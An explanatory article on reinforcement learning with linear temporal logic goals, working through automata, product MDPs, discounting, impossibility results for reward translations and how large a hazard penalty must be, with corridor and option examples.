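# Why penalising constraint violations in the reward is hard when the goal is a temporal-logic formula

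## From a temporal-logic formula to a reward signal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about how events unfold over time, such as "the robot reaches its charging dock and never enters the stairwell". Engineers have long used such statements to check hardware and software against a specification. Since about 2014, researchers have increasingly used them to set tasks for learning agents.

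A reward function assigns numbers to situations, and whoever writes it has to hope that the numbers add up to the behaviour they had in mind. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a formula is a more natural way to state a requirement on a whole course of behaviour, and that anyone can check afterwards, independently of the training, whether the finished agent meets it. They also set out the method that most of the literature follows. It translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that records how much of the formula a run has fulfilled or broken, and combines the automaton with the environment. It then attaches rewards to the combination so that a high total "roughly" (their word) captures success, and runs a standard learning algorithm. The trouble with penalties begins with this approximate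 match between reward and success.

### Environment, policy and return

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state s and action a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history.

In a simple example, a robot starts in cell 2 of a corridor with four cells, numbered 0 to 3. Cell 0 is the goal and cell 3 is a hazard. The robot can wait, which never moves it, or try to go left or right. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, and a move into an end wall leaves the robot where it is. So P(1 | 2, left) = 0.9 and P(3 | 2, left) = 0.1. The learning algorithm is not given these probabilities and can only try actions and observe the results.

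A policy is a rule for choosing actions, π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Each step t of a run brings a reward r_t, and the discounted return adds these up with a weight that shrinks over time:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗ r_t

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 whose exact size strongly affects how much a late reward counts. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, trained agents in a grid world with γ = 0.94 and episodes of 75 steps, so a reward on the last step counted for about 1 per cent of its undiscounted value. In a second environment, with γ = 0.998 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a last-step reward counted for about 14 per cent.

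The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected discounted return from s onward, V^π(s) = E[Σ γᵗ r_t | s₀ = s]. Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value.

### The formula

Formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) are built from atomic propositions, which are true or false in a given state. The corridor example uses two, goal and hazard. A labelling function L maps each state to a label, the set of propositions that are true there: L(0) = {goal}, L(3) = {hazard}, and L(1) = L(2) = ∅. A run of the robot produces an infinite sequence of labels, and an LTL formula is true or false of the whole sequence.

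Apart from the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), the language has two basic operators. X a means that a holds at the next step. a U b, "a until b", means that b holds at some point and that a holds at every step before it. The two operators that do most of the work are abbreviations. F a ("eventually a") is short for true U a, and G a ("always a") is short for ¬F ¬a: there is no moment at which a fails. The robot's task is then

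φ = F goal ∧ G ¬hazard

or in words, reach the goal at some point and never enter the hazard. This is about the smallest formula that has the problem in it. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a conference tutorial, use one of exactly the same shape for a miniature Pac-Man game: always avoid the ghost, and eventually collect the food.

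The "never" in φ still applies after the robot reaches the goal. The similar-looking formula ¬hazard U goal forbids the hazard only until the robot first reaches the goal, so a robot that docked and then rolled into the hazard would satisfy that formula but fail φ.

φ combines a safety property, G ¬hazard, with a liveness property, F goal. A safety property means that nothing bad ever happens. Goodall and colleagues define it exactly as a property for which every violating run has a bad prefix, a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For G ¬hazard, any opening stretch that includes a step into cell 3 is a bad prefix. F goal is a liveness property because it requires something good to happen at some point. It has no bad prefixes, since however long the robot has taken, it might still reach the goal later.

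A finite run can show that φ has failed, but it can't show that φ has succeeded unless the environment rules out the hazard from then on, because G ¬hazard must hold at every future step. Training episodes are finite, so any reward for "success" on this formula is based only on success so far.

### The automaton

To track φ along a run, we only need to know whether the robot has visited the goal and whether it has ever touched the hazard. Three automaton states are enough to record this. The automaton starts in q₀, reads the label of each cell as the robot enters it, and moves as follows.

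| Automaton state | Reads nothing | Reads goal only | Reads hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: goal not yet seen | q₀ | q₁ | q₂ |
| q₁: goal seen | q₁ | q₁ | q₂ |
| q₂: sink | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |

Every arrow out of the sink state q₂ leads back to it, so q₂ represents a violation that nothing later can repair. A run satisfies φ exactly when it reaches q₁ and stays there for ever, so q₁ is the accepting state.

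*Progression* is another way to arrive at the same three states. It rewrites the formula after every step into whatever remains to be fulfilled, and *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) uses it in place of a ready-made automaton. Before the goal, φ itself remains. After the goal, only G ¬hazard remains. After the hazard, the remaining formula is "false" and stays false. It never becomes "true", which is a problem for LTL2Action, an earlier system that Abate and colleagues describe. LTL2Action gives a reward of 1 when the remaining formula becomes "true", so it works for "reach the goal" on its own but would never give a reward under φ.

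The formula G F goal, "always eventually goal", means that the robot returns to the goal infinitely often, as on a patrol. No finite run can show that the formula holds or that it fails. The standard tool for such formulas is a Büchi automaton, which accepts any run that visits an accepting state infinitely often. The three-state machine above already fits this definition, since a run that stays in q₁ forever visits it infinitely often. For full LTL, the literature mostly uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata. These have some nondeterministic transitions, which the agent chooses between using extra actions that change the automaton state but not the environment.

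### The product MDP

Suppose we skip the automaton and assign rewards directly to the cells, with +1 for each step in cell 0 (the goal), −50 for each visit to cell 3 (the hazard), and γ = 0.99. A robot that enters the hazard on its first step, walks back along the corridor, reaches the goal on step 4 and stays there loses about 50 at the hazard and gains about 96 at the goal, for a return of roughly +47. A robot that waits in cell 2 forever gets 0. Both runs fail φ, yet the one that enters the hazard has a much higher return. A larger penalty helps with this particular run, but the robot can still collect the goal reward after entering the hazard. The reward in cell 0 must be the same whether or not the robot has visited cell 3, because it depends only on the current cell.

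*LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, gives the example of an engineer who may want to reward opening the freezer, taking something out and closing the door again. A closed freezer door looks the same before and after, so its current state isn't enough to determine the reward. The policy may also need to depend on what has already happened. In Abate and colleagues' task "visit red at some point, and eventually stay in yellow for good", the right action in the same place depends on whether the agent has already been to red. The running formula can also require a policy with memory. If the goal cell were not a safe place to stop, the robot would have to walk towards the goal in cell 1 on the way in and away from it on the way out.

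The remedy is to make the automaton state part of the state. The product MDP has pairs (s, q) for its states. The environment moves as it always did, and the automaton reads the new label:

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if the automaton moves from q to q′ when it reads L(s′), and 0 otherwise.

In the corridor, the robot starts in (2, q₀). If it tries to go left, it lands in (1, q₀) with probability 0.9 and in (3, q₂) with probability 0.1. From (1, q₀), another attempt to go left leads to (0, q₁) with probability 0.9 and back to (2, q₀) with probability 0.1. In (0, q₁) the robot can wait for ever. From (3, q₂) it can walk back to cell 2, but it arrives in (2, q₂), a different state from the one it started in. Four cells and three automaton states make twelve pairs, of which nine can occur. The pair (0, q₀), for example, cannot, since entering cell 0 moves the automaton on to q₁. (Definitions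 differ slightly here. Goodall and colleagues feed the automaton the label of the cell the robot enters, while some other papers use the cell it leaves, so that the automaton runs one step behind.)

In the product, a policy that looks only at the current pair (s, q) is enough to reach the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) adds that training doesn't require building the full product. The training program stores the current automaton state and updates it at each step, so it doesn't need the unknown probabilities.

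### What counts as the best policy

A temporal-logic formula φ defines an objective, which is to find the policy π that maximises the probability of satisfying φ. This probability is Pr(π ⊨ φ) = E[1(run satisfies φ)], where the indicator is 1 if the run satisfies φ and 0 otherwise. This remains the standard definition, and *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow such specifications, uses it.

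We can calculate the satisfaction probability for the corridor. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances of success from cells 1 and 2 under the policy of going left until the goal and then waiting. Then p₂ = 0.9p₁ and p₁ = 0.9 + 0.1p₂, which gives p₂ ≈ 0.89. No policy does better. A robot that waits in cell 2 for ever or moves right into the hazard has a satisfaction probability of 0.

Most engineers would not regard the two robots as equally bad, since one merely fails to arrive while the other falls down the stairs. Satisfaction probability treats them the same because each run counts only as a success or a failure. Subtracting a penalty for the hazard, and nothing for failing to arrive, therefore adds a preference that φ does not contain. That preference may be sensible, but the resulting problem is no longer the one the formula defined. More explicit ways to express it include maximising a task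 reward subject to a limit on the probability of a violation, or on a separate cost (a constrained MDP).

### Where the reward and the penalty go

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* distinguishes four ways to use a specification when training an agent. Researchers can use it only to grade the finished policy. They can turn it into a sparse reward based on the automaton's accepting states, or into a continuous signal based on the distance to acceptance. They can also run it as a monitor beside the learner, where it adds to the policy's state or restricts the available actions without changing the reward. Penalties fall under the second and third uses because they act through the reward.

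The sparse version uses a reward machine, a finite automaton that outputs rewards based on its own state and on what happens in the environment. Alur and colleagues define it as having a set of internal states, a rule for moving between them, and a separate reward function for each state. Combining the machine with the environment, as above, gives an ordinary reward on pairs (s, q), which any standard algorithm can handle.

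Jackermeier and Abate use the simplest and most common reward, which is 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) start from the same signal in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, and *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) describes the equivalent for formulas over finite runs, with an optional scaling factor. For φ, the reward is 1 for each step in q₁ and 0 for each step in q₀ or q₂.

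*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) handles discounting more carefully, using two discount factors. Accepting states give a reward of 1 − γ_B and use the discount factor γ_B, while all other states give no reward and use γ. If both factors approach 1, and γ does so much faster, the value of each state approaches the probability of satisfying the formula from that state.

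None of these schemes contains an explicit penalty, but reaching the hazard still lowers the agent's return. With γ = 0.99, a robot that can stay in q₁ forever has a return of 100 ahead of it, and it loses all of that if it falls into the sink. The worked example of Camacho and colleagues has the same form. Their agent must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any decorations, and a misstep sends the reward machine to a dead end that gives no further reward.

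Many implementations also treat the sink specially, in one of two ways. One is to subtract a penalty of size C. Abate and colleagues use the 1-or-0 reward as their theoretical objective, but their training procedure adds a reward of −1 for reaching a sink state. They call this important in practice because it lets the policy improve from unsuccessful episodes as well as successful ones. The relative size of the penalty depends on the task. When the task is only to reach something, they end the episode on success, so the total reward for success is 1, the same size as the penalty. On a patrol, the agent can collect 1 many times, so the penalty is small by comparison. They normalise rewards during training to handle these differences in scale.

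The other way is to end the episode at the sink. If no reward is ever negative, this is equivalent to a dead end with zero reward, because both have a value of 0. With negative rewards, the two are no longer equivalent. In the Pac-Man example of Goodall and colleagues, the task reward is +100 for the food and −1 for every other step. Suppose that touching the ghost ended the game and that γ = 0.99. An agent that had not yet learned to find the food would get a return of about −100 by wandering indefinitely but only −1 by running straight into the ghost, so ending the episode would effectively reward the violation.

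### Three difficulties

One difficulty is that the reward may not match the formula, because discounting favours early success, whereas the probability of satisfying the formula does not depend on when success comes. Jackermeier and Abate acknowledge that the policy with the most discounted visits to accepting states need not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. They accept this, arguing that users usually want a task done quickly. Abate and colleagues also keep an ordinary fixed discount factor because they find that training works better with it, although variants with better guarantees exist. These choices are reasonable, but the mismatch remains. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward, even one with memory, can match "reach the goal" across all possible transition probabilities.

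The size of the penalty also matters. In the corridor example, suppose that the robot receives 1 on first reaching the goal, with no discounting, and −C on entering the hazard. Going left succeeds with probability 0.89 and ends in the hazard with probability 0.11, so its expected return is positive only if C is below 8.1. Any positive C below that threshold yields the policy with the highest satisfaction probability. With a larger C, such as 10 chosen out of caution, the best policy is to wait in cell 2 for ever, and the satisfaction probability drops from 0.89 to 0. The threshold depends on how often the robot slips, which is unknown before training.

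The last difficulty is that even a correct reward signal can be hard to learn from. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) identifies the sparsity of automaton-based rewards as the main hurdle, because an agent may have to explore much of the environment blindly before it receives a nonzero reward. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that must keep visiting a red, a yellow and a green region while avoiding a blue one. It receives no reward for the formula until it has happened to visit all three. When they added an ordinary reward for visiting some small purple regions, the agent pursued that reward and ignored the formula. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) therefore adds rewards for intermediate progress. It has to keep a list of unvisited automaton states, excluding sinks,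 so that the agent cannot keep collecting these rewards by moving back and forth between two states.

A penalty adds feedback to some episodes that would otherwise have none, but only about what to avoid. A robot that acts at random from cell 2 reaches the hazard before the goal two times out of three, so in most early episodes it is penalised for entering cell 3 and gets no evidence that cell 0 is worth reaching. Goodall and colleagues add that when reward and safety share a single signal, an update that improves one may worsen the other.

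## Why no discounted reward matches a formula in every environment

Whoever trains an agent on a formula has to fix the reward before anyone knows how the environment behaves. Alur and colleagues turn this into an exact requirement, which they call an optimality-preserving translation. It is a computable procedure that takes the states, the actions, the starting state, the labels and the formula φ, and returns a reward specification φ′. It does not take the unknown transition probabilities P. For every possible P, the result must satisfy

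Π_opt(M, φ′) ⊆ Π_opt(M, φ)

where M is the environment with those probabilities and Π_opt is the set of best policies. Every policy that is best for the reward must also be best for the formula. The inclusion runs in one direction only, so the reward may be pickier than the formula. It may, for example, favour the faster of two routes that are equally likely to succeed.

Alur and colleagues prove that no such translation exists for discounted rewards, even for the formula F b, "eventually b". They give one small set of states, actions and labels for which every discounted reward fails under some choice of probabilities. A discounted reward may well work for given, known probabilities, but no discounted reward chosen in advance works for all of them.

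### The proof

In the proof's environment, the agent's only real decision is at the start. Action 1 leads to b with probability p₁ and otherwise to a dead end. Action 2 leads to a waiting state, where on each later step the agent stays with probability p₃ and moves to b with probability 1 − p₃.

Suppose some discounted reward gives the right answer for all values of p₁ and p₃. We can rescale it so that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. This doesn't change any ranking, because every run is infinite. When both probabilities are 1, action 1 is certain to reach b and action 2 never reaches it, so action 1 must have the higher return, by some gap ε > 0.

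With discounting, everything after step t adds at most γᵗ/(1 − γ) to the return. Choose t large enough that this is below ε/2. For γ = 0.99 and a gap of ε = 1, t = 528 is enough. Then lower p₃ very slightly, so that the agent almost always spends its first t steps in the waiting state. Over those steps its run is identical to one that waits for ever, and later rewards are too small to close the gap, so action 1 still earns more. Finally, lower p₁ by an amount too small to remove that lead. Action 1 still earns more, even though it now reaches b with probability below 1 and action 2 reaches b with probability 1.

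The argument makes no assumption about how the reward depends on the run, so it covers reward machines of any size and rewards that depend on the entire history. It also covers penalties, since a penalty is a low reward before the rescaling. The automaton of the previous section solved the problem of remembering what had happened, but adding more memory cannot solve the problem described here.

### A sure route that is slow

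Some numbers make the proof easier to picture. Let the reward be 1 on first reaching b and 0 otherwise. Option A reaches b at once with probability 0.9 and fails for good with probability 0.1, so it is worth 0.9. Option B reaches b with probability p on each step, for as long as it takes. Its satisfaction probability is 1 for any p above 0. Its discounted value V satisfies V = p + (1 − p)γV, which gives

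V = p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

| Discount factor γ | Value of B, p = 0.01 | Value of B, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, B is worth 0.50, less than A, although B is the better option by the formula. Raising γ to 0.999 makes B worth 0.91, more than A. But if p is 0.001, B is again worth 0.50, less than A. A discount factor of γ gives the agent an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and B's average wait is 1/p steps. When the two are equal, B is worth about half of what it should be.

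B beats A only if γ exceeds (1 − p/0.9)/(1 − p). That threshold is about 0.9989 for p = 0.01 and 0.99989 for p = 0.001. It also rises with A's success probability. If A succeeded with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, the threshold for p = 0.01 would be about 0.9999.

The probability that option B satisfies the formula jumps from 0 at p = 0, where B never reaches b, to 1 at any positive p. Its discounted value rises smoothly from 0 as p grows, so for any fixed γ the reward undervalues B over some range of small p. Alur and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of robustness. A small error in the transition probabilities has only a small effect on which policies are good for a discounted reward, but for a safety formula it can turn the best policy into one that always fails.

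Reward schemes with a proof of correctness have thresholds of this kind too. The method of Bozkurt and colleagues uses two discount factors and gives the right policy once the factors are close enough to 1. Another scheme that Alur and colleagues review sends the agent to an extra final state with probability 1 − λ after each visit to an accepting state, and rewards it for getting there. This works for λ close enough to 1. In both cases "close enough" depends on the unknown probabilities, so Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, object that nobody can certify a fixed choice in advance. In practice, people usually pick a large default value without knowing whether it is large enough.

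Setting γ extremely close to 1 "to be safe" creates other problems. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the discount makes the standard algorithms converge, because each update shrinks the remaining error by the factor γ. As γ approaches 1, the error shrinks more slowly and most such algorithms become increasingly unstable. Over long horizons, the values of a good and a bad action may also be so close that a neural network cannot distinguish them.

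### The same mismatch for safety

Alur and colleagues note that the proof for "eventually b" needs only small changes to cover safety formulas. The consequences are more worrying for these formulas. Suppose the formula is G ¬hazard, entering the hazard incurs a penalty of C, and γ = 0.99. One option enters the hazard immediately with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays safe forever, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0.9. Another option carries a 1 in 2,000 risk of entering the hazard on every step, forever. It eventually enters the hazard with probability 1, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0.

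The expected discounted penalty is 0.1C for the first option and 0.0005C/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9995), or about 0.048C, for the second. The second option is certain to fail, but the reward favours it because its expected penalty is about half as large. Increasing C does not help, since it scales both penalties equally.

Jackermeier and Abate defend discounting on the grounds that users usually want a task done quickly. That is reasonable for the liveness part of the formula, but not for the safety part. Many engineers would prefer A to a route that needs a thousand steps on average, and would say that the formula, not the reward, had left out their preference for speed. But with γ = 0.99, the penalty for falling down the stairs on step 500 is less than 1 per cent of the penalty for falling on the first step, and few people would want an agent to weigh the two falls that way.

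### When the environment is known and the reward still fails

Other researchers have studied what rewards can express when the environment is fixed. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues take tasks stated directly, for instance as an ordering of policies or of trajectories, and look for a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current step. For each of their three types of task, they find cases in which no such reward exists. They also give efficient algorithms that decide whether one exists and construct it if so. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks. The failures in these papers have a different cause from the one in the theorem of Alur and colleagues. Abel and colleagues rule out memory and changes to the environment, so adding an automaton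 state may fix some of their cases. It does not fix the failure in the theorem, which comes from not knowing the transition probabilities.

### Averaging instead of discounting

If the trouble is that late rewards count for too little, an obvious remedy is to weight all steps equally. The limit-average reward of a policy is the expected reward per step over the first t steps, as t grows without bound. (The formal definition uses a lower limit, in case the average never settles.)

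Alur and colleagues show that this gives an optimality-preserving translation for reachability and for safety. For "eventually b", the reward machine gives a reward of 0 on every step until the agent reaches b, and 1 on every step from then on. A run that reaches b has a long-run average of 1, however late it arrives, and any other run has an average of 0. The expected average therefore equals the satisfaction probability. For safety, the reward is 1 on every step until a violation and 0 afterwards. In the example above, A is now worth 0.9 and B is worth 1 for every positive p.

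The same idea covers the corridor formula φ = F goal ∧ G ¬hazard, with the plain 1-or-0 reward from the previous section. A run that satisfies φ eventually enters the accepting state q₁ and stays there, so its reward averages 1. A run that reaches the goal and later falls into the hazard collects only finitely many 1s, so its reward averages 0. This reward therefore matches φ in every environment without a penalty, provided the learner maximises the average and not the discounted sum.

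Average rewards have a different problem with formulas such as G F b, "b again and again for ever". Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, describe a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office, with an electrical wire dangling in the passage between rooms A and B. The robot can reach B the long way, through D and C, and retrace its steps. Or it can try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5 and otherwise opens a shorter circuit. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each completed round and all the corridors are equally long. The safe round has six corridors and the short one four, so the safe plan averages 1/6 of a reward per corridor and the risky plan 0.8 × 1/4, or 1/5. The risky plan has the higher average, although it satisfies the patrol formula with probability 0.8 and the safe plan with probability 1. The risky plan also earns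 more under discounting, at every value of γ.

The reward counts how often the robot completes a round, while the formula requires only that the rounds never stop. Alur and colleagues prove that for G F b no reward machine can avoid this mismatch if it reads only the labels. Any such machine must give a higher average to "b on every step" than to "never b", since otherwise it would fail in an environment that offered just those two. Because the machine has finitely many states, there is a smallest gap between the two averages. There is then a run in which b recurs for ever, but with such long pauses that the average lies within half the gap of "never b". If the agent must choose between this run, for certain, and a gamble that gives b on every step with probability just below 1 and a dead end otherwise, the machine gives the gamble a higher expected reward, even though the gamble is less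 likely to satisfy the formula.

### A translation that works for every such formula

That proof left open whether a reward machine could succeed if it also took the states and actions as input. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that it can. Their result covers all ω-regular objectives, which are the properties of infinite runs that finite automata can recognise. These include every property that LTL can express.

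They first show that the reward needs memory. In their example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. After a successful visit, the car drives around elsewhere forever, so its long-run average reward depends only on that driving. A car that never refuels earns the same average, so no memoryless reward can separate the two, even if the probabilities are fully known. A machine that counts visits solves this example by giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one.

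The general construction relies on end components, which are sets of states and actions within which the agent can remain for ever and reach any state from any other. An end component is accepting if visiting all of its states infinitely often would fulfil the objective. With probability 1, a run that satisfies the objective ends up in an accepting end component. Giving a reward of 1 for every step inside such a component doesn't work, because the agent can stay in one part of the component and collect the reward without ever visiting the state that the objective requires.

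Le and colleagues instead choose small accepting components with exactly one permitted action in each state, which in effect fixes a routine for the agent. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows the routine, and nothing ever again once the agent departs from it. A routine that visits b every thousand steps now receives as much reward as one that visits b every second step, so the patrol robot has no reason to touch the wire.

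This version requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. To remove that requirement, the full machine records every transition it has seen and recomputes the routines from that record. An agent that has lost its reward by leaving a routine gets another chance when it discovers a new transition. The paper proves that no policy's average reward exceeds its satisfaction probability, and that for every policy there is another whose average reward is at least the first one's satisfaction probability, so the two maxima are equal. A policy that is near-optimal for the reward is also near-optimal for the formula, which matters because a learner seldom finds the exact optimum.

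The machine required is exponentially large, because it has a state for every possible record of transitions. If the possible transitions are known, a machine no larger than the automaton for the objective is enough. The theory also assumes finitely many states and actions, all fully observed.

Le and colleagues learn from a limit-average reward by solving a sequence of ordinary discounted problems. In round k they use the discount factor 1 − 1/k, require an accuracy of 1/k and allow a failure probability of 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onward every policy the method produces is optimal. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the method does not need a single discount factor that works for all environments. In the example with options A and B and p = 0.001, the discount factor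 passes the threshold of 0.99989 at about round 9,000.

Nobody running the algorithm would know to wait for round 9,000. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) criticises the method for giving no insight into when the best policy appears, and for coming without an implementation. Le and colleagues themselves point out that average rewards do not allow any guarantee after a finite time.

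### Learning averages without restarts

Model-free algorithms for average rewards learn action values without estimating P. They usually need a communicating environment, one in which every state can be reached from every other. A product MDP with a sink state is not communicating, because the agent cannot leave the sink after a violation. The simple average reward above therefore specifies φ correctly, but the guarantees of the standard learning algorithms do not cover it.

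Kazemi and colleagues avoid the difficulty for part of the logic, the *absolute liveness* properties. These properties, such as F a, G F a and F G a, remain true when any finite stretch of behaviour is added at the beginning. Their reward machine gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and lets the agent reset the automaton to its initial state for a penalty. The resets make every state of the product reachable again. The learning algorithm, Differential Q-learning, uses no discount and subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward.

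The problem of the dangling wire does not return, even though this machine also rewards frequency, because the gamble in that example depends on a dead end and a communicating environment has none. In such an environment, the best satisfaction probability of an absolute liveness property is either 0 or 1. However, the penalty for resetting must be large enough that no policy gains by resetting again and again. The proof sets the required penalty at 1/p_min, where p_min is a lower bound on the long-run frequency of resets under a policy that keeps resetting. This threshold is again unknown, because it depends on the environment, but any larger penalty is also correct.

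In experiments by Kazemi and colleagues, the method reliably converged to optimal policies in a single unbroken run, even where earlier methods failed because the product was not communicating. With restarts allowed, its training time was competitive with that of the earlier methods. But G ¬hazard is not an absolute liveness property, because adding a step into the hazard at the start of a run makes it false, and φ is not one either. Kazemi and colleagues observe that any formula φ can be replaced by F φ, which is an absolute liveness property, and for some tasks it is enough to eventually start behaving correctly. For a robot near a stairwell, however, F φ allows any finite number of falls.

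### Changing what the discount applies to

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) introduces eventual discounting, which discounts only strictly positive rewards. The discount grows when the agent visits an accepting state and not on the steps in between. The long wait in option B therefore doesn't reduce its value, and B has a higher value than A for every p and every γ. Le and colleagues prove that the best policy under this scheme has the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula, and they report experiments in discrete and continuous environments.

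Le and colleagues are more cautious. They count eventual discounting among the translations that preserve optimality only for a suitable discount factor, which again depends on the unknown probabilities. The safety example suggests why. Suppose the agent is in an accepting state on every step but has a 1 in 2,000 chance each time of falling into the sink. Eventual discounting then discounts every step, just as ordinary discounting does. With γ = 0.99, this policy gets about 95 per cent of the maximum return even though it is certain to fail eventually. That is more than a policy that succeeds for ever with probability 0.9 gets. Eventual discounting therefore removes the penalty on slowness but still gives too little weight to late failures.

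### Changing the formula

A more radical response is to build discounting into the logic. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) gives each temporal operator a discount factor λ below 1, so a run gets a score between 0 and 1 instead of "true" or "false". F_λ p scores λⁿ if p first holds at step n. G_λ p scores 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n, and 1 if it never fails. "And" takes the smaller of two scores.

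With the same λ for both operators, φ becomes F_λ goal ∧ G_λ ¬hazard. If λ = 0.99, a run that reaches the goal on step 30 and never touches the hazard scores 0.99³⁰, or 0.74. A run that reaches the goal on step 2 and touches the hazard on step 300 scores 0.95, the smaller of 0.98 for reaching the goal and 0.95 for avoiding the hazard until then. The run that violates φ therefore scores higher than the one that satisfies it.

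The new meaning also produces odd plans when the two halves of the formula conflict. If the only way to the goal leads through the hazard, no policy can satisfy φ, so every policy scores 0. Under the discounted formula, the best plan is to stay out of the hazard for about 69 steps, when 0.99ⁿ falls to one half, and then go through it to the goal as quickly as possible, which scores about 0.5.

In exchange, a reward can match the formula exactly. If all operators share one discount factor λ, some finite reward machine has a discounted return equal to the formula's score on every run. To handle "or", which takes the larger of two scores, the machine tracks the difference between the running totals of the two halves. After n steps the future can add at most λⁿ, so once the difference exceeds λⁿ, the machine can drop the half that is behind. Discounted LTL also allows guarantees from a finite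 amount of data, which ordinary LTL in general does not.

Using different discount factors within one formula can also make any finite memory insufficient. Alur, Bastani and colleagues give an example in which the best policy must remember how long a random delay lasted, and the delay has no upper limit. How to compute a best policy in that case remains an open problem, even when the probabilities are known.

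A fixed deadline is a simpler change of the same sort. "Reach b within 500 steps" needs no discount, and a reward of 1 for success by the deadline matches it exactly. Option B with p = 0.001 then succeeds with probability 0.39, so A is the better choice under this formula. But a deadline makes the logic less expressive, because over a finite run "p again and again" and "p for good from some point on" both reduce to p holding at the last step.

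### Learning the probability directly

Two papers from 2026 present methods that learn the probability of reaching a target directly, without translating the objective into rewards. This approach applies to LTL in general because every LTL objective reduces to reachability on the product MDP. The reduction first finds the states from which the agent can satisfy the formula with certainty, then maximises the probability of reaching one of them.

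The algorithm by Palasamudram and colleagues works in stages. In stage k it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, collects enough runs to estimate a model on that assumption, and computes the best policy for the model. Eventually the assumption becomes correct and the error tolerance falls below the smallest difference between a best policy and a second-best one. With probability 1, the algorithm therefore outputs only optimal policies after some finite stage. That stage depends on the environment instead of an external discount factor, though the learner still cannot know when it has reached it. In tests on standard benchmarks, the algorithm found optimal policies quickly.

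Chang and Bansal avoid the model by using ordinary Q-learning without the discount. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated values for state–action pairs. Target states have a fixed value of 1 and other final states a fixed value of 0, and each update moves Q(s, a) towards the highest value available in the next state. The table converges to 0.9 for option A and 1 for option B. On the benchmarks, the algorithm needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best model-based method.

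The guarantee holds only if there is no region of non-final states in which the agent can stay forever. In the corridor, for example, going left from cell 2 leads to success with probability 0.89. Waiting one step and then going left succeeds with the same probability, so without a discount both actions have the value 0.89. A policy that picks an action with the highest value may then wait every time and never reach the goal. Discounting distorts the objective, but it also gives the agent a reason to act now. Chang and Bansal point to a standard repair, which merges each such region into a single state. However, a learner must know which transitions are possible to find the regions, and the method still needs a table entry for every state and action.

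## How large the penalty has to be

A constructed example with simple numbers shows why a single penalty may not be enough. An agent learns with discount factor γ = 0.95. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −C for entering a hazard, and either event ends the run.

From start 1, two routes lead to the goal. The short route takes 5 steps, and at step 3 the agent falls into a hazard with probability p. The safe route takes 20 steps and has no risk. The short route is worth (1 − p)γ⁵ − pγ³C and the safe route γ²⁰, so the agent takes the safe route only if

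C > ((1 − p)γ⁵ − γ²⁰) / (pγ³)

From start 2 there is only one route. It also takes 5 steps, with a 0.1 risk of a hazard at step 3. The alternative is to stay put for ever, which is worth 0. The agent sets out only if 0.9γ⁵ is larger than 0.1γ³C, which means that C must be below 9γ², or about 8.1. (The corridor robot had nearly the same threshold, but that is a coincidence.)

| | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.995 |
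|---|---|---|
| Start 1 needs C above, if p = 0.1 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Start 1 needs C above, if p = 0.01 | 48 | 6.2 |
| Start 1 needs C above, if p = 0.001 | 480 | 71 |
| Start 2 needs C below | 8.1 | 8.9 |

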